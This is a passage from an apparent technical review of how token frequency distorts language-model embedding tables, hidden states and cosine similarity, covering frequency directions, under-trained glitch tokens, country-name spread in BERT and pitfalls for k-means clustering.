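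The effect of frequency on similarity also depends on the embedding method. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias* (2022) trained Word2Vec, GloVe and FastText on the same Wikipedia text and compared the cosine similarity of random word pairs from different frequency bands. In all three, pairs of very common words had the highest average similarity. GloVe was the only method that also gave fairly high similarity to words of similar frequency throughout the range, and low similarity to words of very different frequency.

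### A direction that tracks log frequency

In language models, a single direction in the embedding table can track log frequency closely. Anyone with a model's weights and a large sample of text can fit it in four steps:

1. Split the text with the model's tokenizer and count each token.
2. Express the embeddings in terms of their principal components, keeping all of them.
3. Test each component separately for a linear relation with log frequency, and keep those that pass a significance threshold tightened for the number of tests.
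4. Fit log frequency to all the kept components together. The weights of this fit define one direction.

In most of the 20 models tested, a token's position along this direction correlates with its log frequency at about 0.9. The models range from 10 million to 70 billion parameters and include base, instruction-tuned and code models. Where a model has separate input and output tables, the direction exists in both. Chance can't explain a correlation this high in a large vocabulary, since fitting 768 random coordinates to GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give about 0.12.

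The counts are less certain, because most developers don't publish their training text. For 18 of the models, the counts come from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages used as a proxy. A poor proxy should lower the correlation, and the CodeGemma models, which were trained largely on code, have the lowest values. The other two models are small and were trained on Shakespeare, so exact counts are available, and one of them has the highest correlation of all. But their tokens are single characters, and Shakespeare's works contain only about 65 different ones. A fit with dozens of coordinates can closely match 65 points whatever the points represent, so these two models add little evidence.

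The fitted direction may measure how much training has shaped a token's vector, rather than a learned representation of rarity. Each occurrence of a token lets training add information to its vector, so a rare token's vector may just contain less information of every kind. This explanation is plausible for tokens that occur only once or twice, which the direction fits badly. It is less convincing for the order of common tokens along the direction, since they have all had many updates.

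GPT-2 also has a use for frequency in its output table, as *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found. Its final layer normalization adds a learned shift *b* to each hidden state just before the model scores the next token. If *h* is the hidden state without the shift, the score of token *v* is

(h + b) · e(v) = h · e(v) + b · e(v)

The second term is the same in every context, so it gives each token a fixed bonus. In GPT-2 small, this bonus rises with word frequency. Removing the direction of *b* from the output embeddings also made them more evenly spread. The model therefore uses a frequency direction to make common words more likely, which is hard to describe as just an absence of learning. Llama and other models whose normalization has no shift would have to produce such a bonus through the hidden states.

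The direction fitted by regression seems to matter less to the model's predictions. Adding it to GPT-2 small's last hidden state can change a prediction from *Paris* to the more common *London* or the rarer *Cologne*, but only if the amount added is unusually large. Tokens of similar frequency have similar positions along the direction whether or not the model uses it, so its use makes little difference when interpreting clusters.

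### A close fit can involve little variance

A fit can predict log frequency with a correlation of 0.9 even if frequency accounts for little of the table's variance, because the fit can combine many directions that are each only weakly related to frequency. Principal components are uncorrelated, so the squares of their correlations with log frequency add up to the square of the combined correlation. Thirteen components with a correlation of 0.25 each are enough to reach 0.9, since 13 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.81 = 0.9². Frequency accounts for only 6.25 percent of the variance within each of these components. If the 13 together held half of the table's variance, frequency would account for about 3 percent of the total. K-means might then form clusters that have little to do with frequency.

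Nathan Godey's post *How word frequency affects language models* measured how individual directions in BERT's input embeddings correlate with word frequency. Only the few directions with the most variance correlated with frequency, and those correlations reached just 0.25 or so. Godey concludes that most of the variance has some correlation with frequency, but a correlation of 0.25 leaves about 94 percent of the variance along a direction unexplained.

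However, the 25 percent may understate the relation. Godey describes the variable as word frequency, not its logarithm, and a few very common tokens dominate any correlation with raw frequency. In a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens that follows Zipf's law with α = 1, log frequency correlates with raw frequency at only about 0.22. The top direction in BERT could therefore be mostly log frequency if Godey used raw frequency, but it is mostly something else if Godey used the logarithm. The 0.9 from the fitted direction can't settle which is true, because it doesn't measure variance.

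### Long and short vectors

Claims about where rare tokens lie seem to contradict each other. In Word2Vec, Gong and colleagues found rare words near the origin and popular words far from it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, found the opposite in BERT's embedding table:

| Frequency rank | Average length | Average distance to 3 nearest neighbours |
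|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Beyond 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 |

In *Evade the Trap of Mediocrity*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2022) trained a model with GPT-2's architecture on short stories and found that, as in BERT, frequent tokens had shorter output embeddings. Log frequency accounted for 83.5 percent of the variation in 1/length.

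The training methods can explain the difference. Vectors usually start close to the origin. Word2Vec updates a word's vector only when it samples that word, and Gong and colleagues found that popular words moved about twice as far as rare ones during training. A language model with a full softmax updates every output embedding at every step, so rare tokens move too. BERT and GPT-2 use the same table for input and output, so these updates also change their input embeddings. Even with these updates, vector length can either increase or decrease with token frequency. In the smallest model that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained, changing only the optimizer reversed the direction of the relation.

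*An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found that rare words in multilingual BERT lie near the origin and frequent words lie far from it. It measured hidden states, so this finding doesn't contradict the result for BERT's embedding table.

Rare words in BERT lie farther from their neighbours, largely because their embedding vectors are longer. If a word's vector and its neighbours' vectors were equally long, the distances in the table would correspond to cosines of about 0.67, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.60. Measured by cosine, the rarest group is no more isolated than the words ranked 100 to 500.

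In the GPT-2-style model, by contrast, the rarest tokens and the most frequent 10 percent each lay close together, while tokens of medium frequency were further apart. The two results may still be compatible. The last BERT group appears to end at rank 10,000 in a vocabulary of about 30,000, so the BERT measurements probably don't include the rarest tokens.

Vector length also affects some measures of how evenly embeddings are spread. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Okumura, 2024) reports isotropy, the evenness score that Yu and colleagues also used, for two pretrained models. In RoBERTa it was 0.694 for frequent tokens, 0.501 for medium-frequency ones and 0.315 for rare ones. In BART the values were 0.851, 0.668 and 0.515. The score uses exponentials of dot products, so it can fall when vectors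 get longer even if their directions stay the same. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from differences in vector length.

### Tokens the model never saw

A tokenizer's vocabulary can contain tokens that hardly ever occur in the model's training text, because developers often build the vocabulary from different text. The best-known example is *SolidGoldMagikarp*, a username. Such tokens are often called glitch tokens, because a model may produce garbled text or fail to repeat them when they appear in a prompt.

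Rumbelow and Watkins came across such tokens in January 2023 while clustering the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J (*SolidGoldMagikarp II*). The tokens were among the closest to the mean of the whole vocabulary. This seems to conflict with the theory in the previous section, in which training pushes unseen tokens away from the hidden states and potentially very far from the origin.

The conflict disappears once we distinguish between distance from the origin and distance from the mean. Suppose each embedding in a tied table has two coordinates, the first for the shared push away from the hidden states and the second for meaning. Two common words are at (1, 2) and (1, −2). The push has moved two rare words further, to (3, 2) and (3, −2). It has moved a token that never occurs as far as the rare words, but training has given that token no meaning, so it is at (3, 0). The mean of all five is (2.2,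 0).

| | Distance from the origin | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Rare words | 3.61 | 2.15 |
| Unseen token | 3.00 | 0.80 |

Common words have the shortest vectors, rare words have the longest, and the unseen token is closest to the mean. In a real table, meaning spreads over hundreds of coordinates, so most tokens are far from the mean, and a token whose vector encodes no meaning is even easier to distinguish.

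This account fits GPT-2, which has tied weights. GPT-J has separate tables, and there the outcome depends on details of training, which Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, worked out for a wide range of models:

| Table | What changes an unseen token's vector | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Output table, or one tied table | The push away from hidden states | In a direction shared with other unseen tokens |
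| Separate input table, weight decay on every row | Weight decay | Near the origin |
| Separate input table, no decay on unused rows | Nothing | At its starting value, usually short |

The second case includes version 1.7 of OLMo, an open model with public training data. The third includes Pythia, whose weight decay skips tokens absent from the current batch, and the first version of OLMo, which applied no decay to embeddings. In an untied input table whose mean is close to the origin, an unseen token with a very short vector will also be close to the mean. So GPT-2 and GPT-J can have the same strange tokens near the mean for different reasons.

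A token can be well trained in one table and untrained in the other. The embedding of Jamba's start-of-text marker shows clear signs of training, but in tests the model never gave the marker a probability above about one in a hundred million as the next token.

Land and Bartolo used these patterns to find under-trained tokens. In untied models they looked for short input embeddings, and in tied models they measured each token's cosine distance to the average of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2 percent of its vocabulary, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 percent. Testing the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7 confirmed 191 tokens, of which 175 were in the shortlist of 993.

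Their indicators also correlated strongly with token counts in OLMo's training data across ten orders of magnitude, well beyond the tokens they were looking for. Because these counts come from the data the model was trained on, they give stronger evidence that embeddings track frequency than the fits based on OpenWebText. The correlation also gives some support to the idea that the frequency direction measures how much training has shaped a vector, since one of the indicators is the distance from untrained tokens.

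Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary, or 50 to 500 tokens out of 50,000. If that vocabulary were divided into 500 clusters, these tokens could fill up to five clusters of average size. They can also distort how people read other clusters. Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding them closest to the centres of clusters that otherwise made sense. If a cluster's centre is 2 units from the overall mean and its members are 3 units from their centre, a token at the overall mean is closer to the centre than any member. Someone who labels clusters by the tokens nearest their centres could therefore get the same strange strings for several unrelated clusters.

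Later additions to a vocabulary can leave a similar trace. Rakuten 7B extends an existing model with extra Japanese tokens and further training. When Land and Bartolo plotted its tokens by their two indicators of how much a token has been trained, the added tokens formed a separate cluster. The cluster therefore reflects the tokens' training history, though it would be easy to mistake for a cluster of Japanese meanings.

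### Frequent tokens settle first

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, show how these differences develop. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* divided the 1,000 most frequent words into groups of 100 and compared the distances between embeddings within each group at every checkpoint with those at the end of training. It used Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, which both have separate input and output tables. The top 100 words reached their final arrangement clearly faster than the next 100 and were the only group to lose all trace of their random starting values. Each occurrence changed a frequent word's embedding less than a rarer word's, but the frequent words occurred so much more often that they still settled first.

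Even the thousandth most frequent English word is common, so these results probably understate how much randomness remains in the embeddings of rare tokens. The study also can't separate the effects of frequency and grammar, because the most frequent words are mostly function words such as *the* and *of*, which settled faster than words with specific meanings.

The agreement between embedding distances and human similarity ratings levelled off after about 15 percent of training, while the agreement with frequency rank kept rising. Clusters from a late checkpoint may therefore follow frequency more than clusters from an early one, although the study did not include a clustering test. Meaning continued to develop later in training, when the pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals.

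Bernas and colleagues measured how much each token's embedding changes after the early phase of training. They averaged the embedding over the later checkpoints and calculated how far it lay from that average at each checkpoint. In Pythia models of 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters and two SmolLM2 models, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency, so frequent tokens tended to vary less. In EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in masked words, the correlation was about −0.2 for the smaller version and 0.1 for the larger one.

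Bernas and colleagues see EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same pattern, since the smallest and largest distances in the larger version still shifted mildly in the expected direction. But its average correlation has the opposite sign, so the averages provide little evidence of the pattern. They suggest that masking half of the tokens, or balancing the training data across languages, may have weakened the effect. They did not train models to test either explanation.

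They also interpret the movement as random variation around a settled position, which is doubtful for rare tokens. A token still moving steadily toward its final position would also be far from its average, and the late changes in rare nouns show that some tokens do this. Rare tokens may also move further in absolute terms because their vectors are longer. The correlation of −0.5 is therefore good evidence that frequent tokens are more stable in these models, but not that rare tokens have settled and only fluctuate.

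### Anisotropy in six recent models

The models in most of these studies are small or several years old. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input tables of six newer ones, from 135 million to 671 billion parameters, before any centering:

| Model | Average cosine between tokens | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
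| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model apart from SmolLM2, because its mean vector is long. Its average cosine of 0.05 contradicts this. The mean's length has to be compared with the lengths of the embeddings themselves. If all the embeddings in a table have similar lengths, the average cosine is roughly the square of the ratio between the mean's length and a typical embedding's length. By that estimate, a typical embedding has a length of about 98 in GPT-OSS-120B and about 3 in SmolLM2. GPT-OSS-120B's embeddings would then be long but fairly evenly spread in direction. A minority of very long vectors pointing the same way could also produce a long mean, and we can't rule that out from the mean's length and the average cosine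 alone.

By average cosine similarity, only SmolLM2 is strongly anisotropic, which Shravan attributes to the model's small size and limited training. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 have the two lowest averages. Both have separate input and output tables, while SmolLM2, Llama and Gemma tie theirs. This fits the account of drift in tied output embeddings, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 are also far larger than the other three models, so size could explain the difference just as well.

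The narrow cone reported for older models is therefore not typical of these newer input tables. Frequency may still shape them, however. Shravan did not compare the embeddings with token frequency, and k-means grouped the four toy words by frequency even though their embeddings were not anisotropic.

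## Frequency in hidden states and in similarity scores

A token has one vector in the embedding table but a different hidden state for each occurrence, because the context varies. These hidden states form a cloud. The token's frequency affects where the cloud lies and how wide it is, and the width alone can change similarity scores.

Ethayarajh measured the width of a word's cloud by self-similarity, the average cosine between the word's vectors in different contexts minus the average for random words. Self-similarity is lower when the vectors are more spread out, and it fell toward the upper layers of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. Words such as *the*, *of* and *to* had some of the lowest values. These words have few distinct meanings, so Ethayarajh attributes their spread to the variety of contexts they appear in. Subclusters within a word's cloud therefore need not correspond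 to its senses.

A single fixed vector is also a poor substitute for a word's full set of vectors. Ethayarajh found that the best single direction accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation in a word's vectors on average, after subtracting the share that such a direction accounts for among random words.

### Identifying a word from one of its vectors

Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, tested how easily a word can be identified from its BERT vector. They split 24,000 randomly chosen words into 24 groups of 1,000. For each group they trained a linear classifier, called an identity probe, on one vector per word and tested it on ten more vectors of each word. Each vector was an average over BERT's last four layers. They estimated word frequency in BERT's training text from counts in Wikipedia and a collection of books.

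The probes were right about 90 percent of the time, but their error rate was 40 percent for words with over 10 million occurrences, compared with 3 percent for words with 100 to 1,000. It was also 34 percent for words with more than ten dictionary senses, compared with 4 percent for words with one.

Zhou and colleagues interpret this as frequent words being harder to separate with a linear boundary. But a probe with one training vector per word mostly tests how well a single occurrence represents the others, and more examples might have separated the frequent words too. The two groups also differ in subword status. BERT's vocabulary contains words that occur roughly 10,000 times or more, so its tokenizer split practically all the words in the rarest group into pieces. Comparing 40 percent with 3 percent therefore can't distinguish the effect of splitting from the effect of frequency.

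In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues controlled for context by inserting 500 words into the same 30 sentences. They trained a classifier to identify the sentence from the inserted word's vector alone. The classifier failed in 4.5 percent of cases for words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences, and in under 0.07 percent for words with more than 100,000. Because every word appeared in the same sentences, a greater variety of contexts can't explain the gap. BERT apparently puts more information about the sentence into the vector of a frequent word.

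### The size of the cloud

To measure the spread of each word's vectors directly, Zhou and colleagues took ten vectors for each of 500 words and computed the radius of the smallest ball containing all ten. The radius had a 0.63 correlation with log frequency. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) repeated this with 39,621 words and got 0.62. Other measures of spread, such as the average distance between pairs, gave similar results.

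Both papers note that in 768 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1 percent makes its volume about 2,084 times as large. The figure is correct but not very informative, because similarity scores depend on distances and angles, which barely change when the radius grows by 1 percent.

Frequent words tend to have more senses, which could also explain their wider clouds. Across about 1,250 words in the 2022 paper, frequency alone accounted for 48 percent of the variation in radius, the number of senses alone for 45 percent, and the two together for 58 percent. Either variable could explain 35 of those 58 points, while only frequency explains another 13 and only the number of senses explains the last 10. So frequency has its own effect on cloud size, but a much smaller one than the correlation of 0.62 suggests.

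### Errors against human judgments

Wide clouds of embeddings would matter less if cosine similarity still agreed with human judgments. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2021 on a dataset where ten people rated how similar two words were, with each word shown in a sentence. They fitted a line to predict the human rating from the cosine, then examined where it was wrong.

The errors correlated with the radius of the ball around both words' vectors. *Alcohol* and *chemistry* had one of the smallest balls, and their similarity was 5.8 as predicted from cosine but 3.6 as rated by people. *Eliminate* and *out* had one of the largest, with a predicted similarity of 0.76 and a human rating of 4.4. Zhou and colleagues split the pairs into four groups by human rating because the errors were larger for more similar words. The correlation between error and radius was 0.42 in the group with the most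 similar pairs and between 0.24 and 0.31 in the other three.

The errors correlated with frequency itself at only 0.10 to 0.20, so frequency accounts for at most about 4 percent of the variation in the errors within a group. The 0.42 figure is evidence about the size of the cloud, which frequency only partly predicts.

The geometric argument for a link is simple in two dimensions. Seen from the origin, a ball with radius *r* and its centre at distance *c* covers an angle of

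2 arcsin(r / c)

Suppose the centre is 10 units away and the comparison vector is at 45 degrees to it, a cosine of 0.71. With a radius of 2, the ball covers 23 degrees, and the cosines with its points range from 0.55 to 0.83. With a radius of 5, it covers 60 degrees, and the cosines range from 0.26 to 0.97. A single pair of occurrences from a wide cloud can therefore give a score much too high or too low. This argument gives no reason to expect scores that are too low on average.

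Zhou and colleagues (2022) found that cosine similarity between two uses of a word tended to be lower for more frequent words. They used WiC, a test of sentence pairs that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, *carry* has different meanings in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". Log frequency accounted for 13 percent of the variation in similarity among pairs with the same meaning and 14 percent among pairs with different meanings. The effect remained when they controlled for the number of senses, for nouns versus verbs, and for whether the word had the same form in both sentences.

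They then counted a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine was above 0.8, the cutoff that worked best on the training data. In the most frequent tenth of the examples, 54 percent had the same meaning according to the human labels, but only 25 percent had a cosine above the cutoff.

Adding frequency to the formula hardly improved predictions of the similarity ratings. Cosine alone explained 44.3 percent of the variation in the ratings, and cosine with frequency explained 44.6 percent. This small gain is compatible with a larger effect at a fixed cutoff. If many pairs lie near the cutoff, a modest drop in their cosines reclassifies a lot of them but has little effect on predictions over the full range of ratings. Several clustering methods use such a cutoff, linking all vectors with a cosine above some value.

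### Why frequent words get low cosines

Zhou and colleagues (2022) explain the low scores with a ball that grows while staying tangent to the comparison vector. This explanation assumes much of the result, because the centre of such a ball has to move away from that vector as the ball grows. They acknowledge that it also can't explain why a frequent word has low similarity to itself.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, provide what is missing. For the vectors of any one token,

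mean squared length = squared length of the mean vector + variance

This is the textbook formula for variance, and it always holds. BERT and RoBERTa normalise every vector at the end of each block, which keeps the left side nearly the same for all tokens. A token with a more spread-out cloud must then have a shorter mean vector. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira give two examples from the sixth layer of BERT:

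| | *once* | *winked* |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared length | 494.1 | 485.6 |
| Squared length of the mean | 239.9 | 404.5 |
| Variance | 254.2 | 81.1 |
| Second row divided by first | 0.49 | 0.83 |

The last row is roughly the average cosine between two occurrences of the same word. The average dot product between independent occurrences equals the squared length of the mean vector. Dividing this by the mean squared length gives approximately the average cosine if the vectors have similar lengths.

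The same calculation applies to two different words. Suppose their mean vectors point in the same direction. If both clouds are like that of *once*, the average cosine between their occurrences is 0.49. If both are like that of *winked*, it is 0.83. Two frequent words can therefore get a low score even when their mean vectors point in the same direction. Comparing the mean vectors instead of single occurrences would give a cosine of 1 in both cases.

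In the same layer, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that variance rose and the mean vector became shorter as log frequency increased, while the mean squared length hardly changed. A small part of the rise in variance comes from the calculation. They counted frequency in the same sample that supplied the vectors, and the formula understates the variance by 10 percent on average for a token with only ten independent occurrences. This bias falls to 1 percent at 100 occurrences, so it can't explain a trend that continues up to 100,000.

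The trade-off is almost exact in the middle layer of RoBERTa-large, where each extra unit of squared mean length comes with 1.008 fewer units of variance. It is much weaker in GPT-2, where the slope is about −0.2 at its steepest and mean length accounts for only around half of the variation in variance. GPT-2 normalises vectors where they enter attention and the feedforward network, which leaves the length of the hidden state free to vary. Most current decoders, the models that generate text left to right, do the same, so the BERT figures probably don't apply to them.

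### Country names

Zhou and colleagues (2021) chose country names as a case where such distortions could do harm. They expected the embeddings of names that are common in English books and Wikipedia to spread more widely. The average radius of this spread was 92 percent of the North American average for Europe, 91 percent for Asia, 89 percent for South America and 85 percent for Africa. Names of countries with a higher gross domestic product tended to have a larger radius, with a correlation of 0.36.

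To rule out differences in context, they put every name into the same sentences, such as "This year I want to visit [country name] and try their local cuisine." The African average rose only to 87 percent, and the European average fell to 89. Multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in English and about a hundred other languages, showed a similar pattern.

Country names with smaller balls also tended to be more similar to other country names. *United States* had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with one other country name, *Canada* with 6, *Algeria* with 37 and *Venezuela* with more than 50. Clustering these vectors might put dozens of poorer countries in one group and leave the United States by itself. Such a group may mostly contain names that appeared less often in BERT's training data, but it could easily be mistaken for BERT's concept of the developing world.

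The link to frequency is tentative because the reported correlation uses gross domestic product as a proxy for frequency. The North American average is based on very few countries, since Zhou and colleagues list Central America and the Caribbean separately. Without North America, the regional averages differ by only a few points, and those for Europe and Asia are nearly equal.

### Regions and clusters

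Frequency also affects where a word's embeddings lie. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* plotted multilingual BERT's embeddings of words from English, Spanish and Arabic Wikipedia and found that words of similar frequency clustered together in all three languages. It represented each word by the average of its pieces' vectors, which can itself shorten the vectors of rare words. Fine-tuning a model for a task changes these local structures, according to *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021).

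Li and colleagues, who found short vectors for frequent words in BERT's embedding table, used the table as a stand-in for the hidden states. Their reason is that the model multiplies the two to score a word. In a well-trained model, the score of word *v* in context *c* is approximately

h(c) · e(v) ≈ PMI(v, c) + log p(v) + λ(c)

where PMI, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often *v* occurs in that context than its overall frequency would predict, p(v) is that overall frequency, and λ(c) is the same for all words. The first term reflects meaning and the second is pure frequency. Li and colleagues conclude that frequency can mislead similarity scores between hidden states as well.

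The conclusion is reasonable, but the embedding table is a poor guide to the details. Frequent words lie close to neighbouring words in the table, whereas in the hidden states the vectors for different occurrences of the same frequent word are the most spread out. The table can't show the spread between occurrences because it holds only one vector per word.

They also tested a remedy, BERT-flow, which learns a reversible mapping from BERT's sentence vectors to an evenly spread Gaussian distribution. On a standard benchmark of sentence similarity, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.59 to 0.71, but on another dataset, SICK-R, it fell from 0.64 to 0.63. The gain on the first shows that the sentence vectors contained information about meaning that plain cosine similarity missed. Because the mapping reshapes the whole distribution, the results don't show how much of the problem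 was due to frequency. Other features of the geometry, such as outlier dimensions (single coordinates with very large values), can also distort cosines.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that the narrow cone is misleading for hidden states too. They found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (curved surfaces or lines within the larger space), and argue that the vectors are evenly spread once one accounts for this structure. A few clusters far from the origin can produce a high average cosine, even if the vectors in each cluster are spread evenly around its centre.

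Manifolds are a particular problem for k-means, which divides any set of vectors into the requested number of clusters. If the vectors form one continuous surface, the boundaries between clusters don't correspond to gaps in the data. If frequency changed gradually along the surface, neighbouring clusters would just be neighbouring frequency bands.

Even without manifolds, k-means assigns most of its clusters to frequent words when it runs on ordinary text. If each word had one cluster, it would contribute its number of occurrences times its variance to the total error. Suppose *once* occurs 100 times as often as *winked*. With the variances above, *once* contributes 313 times as much error, so splitting its cloud by context lowers the total far more than giving *winked* its own cluster. Rare words therefore end up sharing clusters. Sampling the same number of occurrences for every word removes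 the factor of 100, but *once* still contributes about three times as much error as *winked*.

### From lower to upper layers

A token's frequency is the same at every occurrence, so it can explain variance between tokens but not variance among occurrences of the same token. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira split the total variance into these two parts for about 12 million vectors in each of six BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models. The share between tokens fell with depth in all six, so the maximum share that the current token's frequency could explain also fell.

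In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how token frequency relates to hidden states at each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each layer's vectors from 1,000 sentences, then scored the tokens in 5,000 other sentences by how unlikely their vectors were under that distribution. The score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean after rescaling the space so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. In the lower layers, the scores correlated strongly with log frequency, with rarer tokens lying farther from the mean. The correlation weakened toward the upper layers, and by the last layer a little remained in BERT and RoBERTa but none in XLNet.

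They could not explain the decline, but part of it may follow from the method. If a share *p* of the fitted vectors are identical, their squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean can't exceed (1 − p)/p. A token that makes up 5 percent of the text and always has the same vector therefore has a squared distance of at most 19, while the average over all fitted vectors is 768, the number of dimensions. This forces common tokens toward the centre in the lowest layer, whatever the model has learned. In higher layers, context spreads out each token's vectors, so the limit no longer applies to single occurrences. The correlation could therefore fade even if the vectors still contained just as much information about frequency.

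The rescaling is another reason for caution, because it gives low-variance directions the same weight as high-variance ones, whereas k-means on raw vectors does not. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022), a thesis that includes the same experiment, plots RoBERTa's vectors along their top two principal components at layers 1, 4, 7 and 10. The rarest 20 percent of tokens occupy a different region from the rest at all four layers. Clustering raw vectors from layer 10 may therefore still produce frequency groups, although the correlation has weakened by then.

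Distance from the centre depends more on the sentence in later layers. In RoBERTa, wrong word forms, as in "The cats won't eating the food", generally raised the scores from layer 3 or 4 onward, and mismatched meanings generally raised them from about layer 9.

### The frequency of the next token

A decoder's last hidden state is used to predict the next token. When the context gives little information about that token, the best prediction is close to the overall distribution of tokens, so the hidden state can reflect token frequency regardless of how common the current token is.

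*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that the less certain a model's prediction was, the closer it came to the overall token distribution. It also found token frequency neurons, which affect the prediction through a frequency direction, in models including GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. Some of these neurons move the prediction toward the overall distribution, and others move it away. To identify them, the study switched a neuron off and measured how much of the effect on the loss disappeared when the prediction could not change along the frequency direction.

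The four toy words show the effect on a hidden state. Their first coordinate encodes frequency and their second meaning. When they serve as output embeddings, the hidden state (1, 1) gives *dog* 86 percent, *car* 12 percent and *whippet* 2 percent. If a token frequency neuron lowers the first coordinate to 0.5, *dog* falls to 78 percent, and *car* and *whippet* are both at about 10 percent. The meaning coordinate is still 1, so both hidden states favor animals equally. But they are half a unit apart, and a clustering algorithm could separate them. A researcher who looked only at the tokens in the resulting clusters could miss that the clusters differ in how strongly the model relies on overall frequency.

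Not all models keep this information in the hidden states. BERT adds the bonus for common words after the last layer, through a learned shift in the prediction head. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* found that the hidden states before that point were nearly at right angles to the shift, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08, and concluded that the frequency bias does not exist in them. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, but most of the bonus clearly comes from the head. The result also concerns only the words BERT is about to predict. The frequency of a word already in the text can still affect its hidden state, as the bounding balls show.

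### Newer decoder models

Few studies have replicated this work on current decoders. The results from the identity probe, the bounding balls and the comparisons with human judgments all come from BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions, or from its multilingual version. It is still unknown how wide the clouds of frequent words are in recent Llama or Qwen models.

Evidence about the frequency of predicted tokens is more recent. According to *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), language models store a unigram prior (the overall token distribution) along a direction and add more or less of it to a prediction. On this account, token frequency neurons are one part of a more general mechanism. A loading factor λ measures how much of the prior the model adds. In some models, including Llama-3.1-70B, λ is negative when the context is rich, so the model pushes predictions away from common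 tokens. The frequency component of a hidden state can therefore change sign with the amount of context, and two occurrences of the same word can differ in this component just because one has more context.

Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, studied rare tokens in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M by switching off neurons in the last feedforward layer one at a time. For rare tokens, about 15 to 20 neurons had far more influence on the loss than the trend across the other neurons would predict. Common tokens had no such group. The activations of these influential neurons were no more clustered than those of randomly chosen neurons. This result is about clusters of neurons, so it neither supports nor contradicts the finding that rare tokens' vectors share a region. It is unclear which tokens count as rare, because the main text divides them at the median frequency while the appendix uses fewer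 than 100 occurrences.

Bernas and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens in Pythia and SmolLM2 have less capacity to vary across contexts because their embeddings change less during training. This recent claim also seems to contradict the finding that frequent words vary more across contexts in BERT. But an embedding that hardly changes during training can still lead to very different hidden states once attention adds the context, so the suggested limit needs to be tested on hidden states.

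For every hidden state, such a test would have to include the frequency of both the current token and the tokens the model predicts next. In ordinary text the two are related, since a word like *of* tends to precede certain kinds of words. Researchers who record only the current token's frequency could attribute a difference to it that comes from the prediction.

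## Whole words, word pieces and spelling form

A tokenizer can represent the same letters with different tokens, each with its own embedding. Which token it uses depends on where the letters appear in a word, whether a space precedes them and whether they are capitalized. These distinctions have little to do with meaning, but they apply to thousands of tokens, so they can divide an embedding table into groups.

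### Groups that come from the tokenizer

BERT's tokenizer puts ## in front of every piece except a word's first, so *king* and *##king* are separate tokens. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, point out that the two need not be similar. For example, the tokenizer splits *hitchhiking* into *hitch*, *##hi* and *##king*, though the word is unrelated to *king*.

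GPT tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token. *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* (Haslett and Cai, 2025) gives the example of *bat*, which has two versions in GPT-4's vocabulary. The version with a space begins *baton* and *bathe*, while the version without one occurs inside *verbatim*. Capitals can also change the split completely. *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025) notes that GPT-4 divides *encodings* into *enc* and *odings*, but *ENCODINGS* into *EN*, *COD* and *INGS*.

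Tokenization also differs between scripts because GPT tokenizers work on bytes. An Arabic letter takes two bytes and a Chinese character three, so a token can be a fraction of a character. Of the 36,337 Arabic words that Haslett and Cai sampled, 63 percent began with the same byte, so a token consisting of only that byte can hardly indicate what a word means.

### Splitting follows frequency

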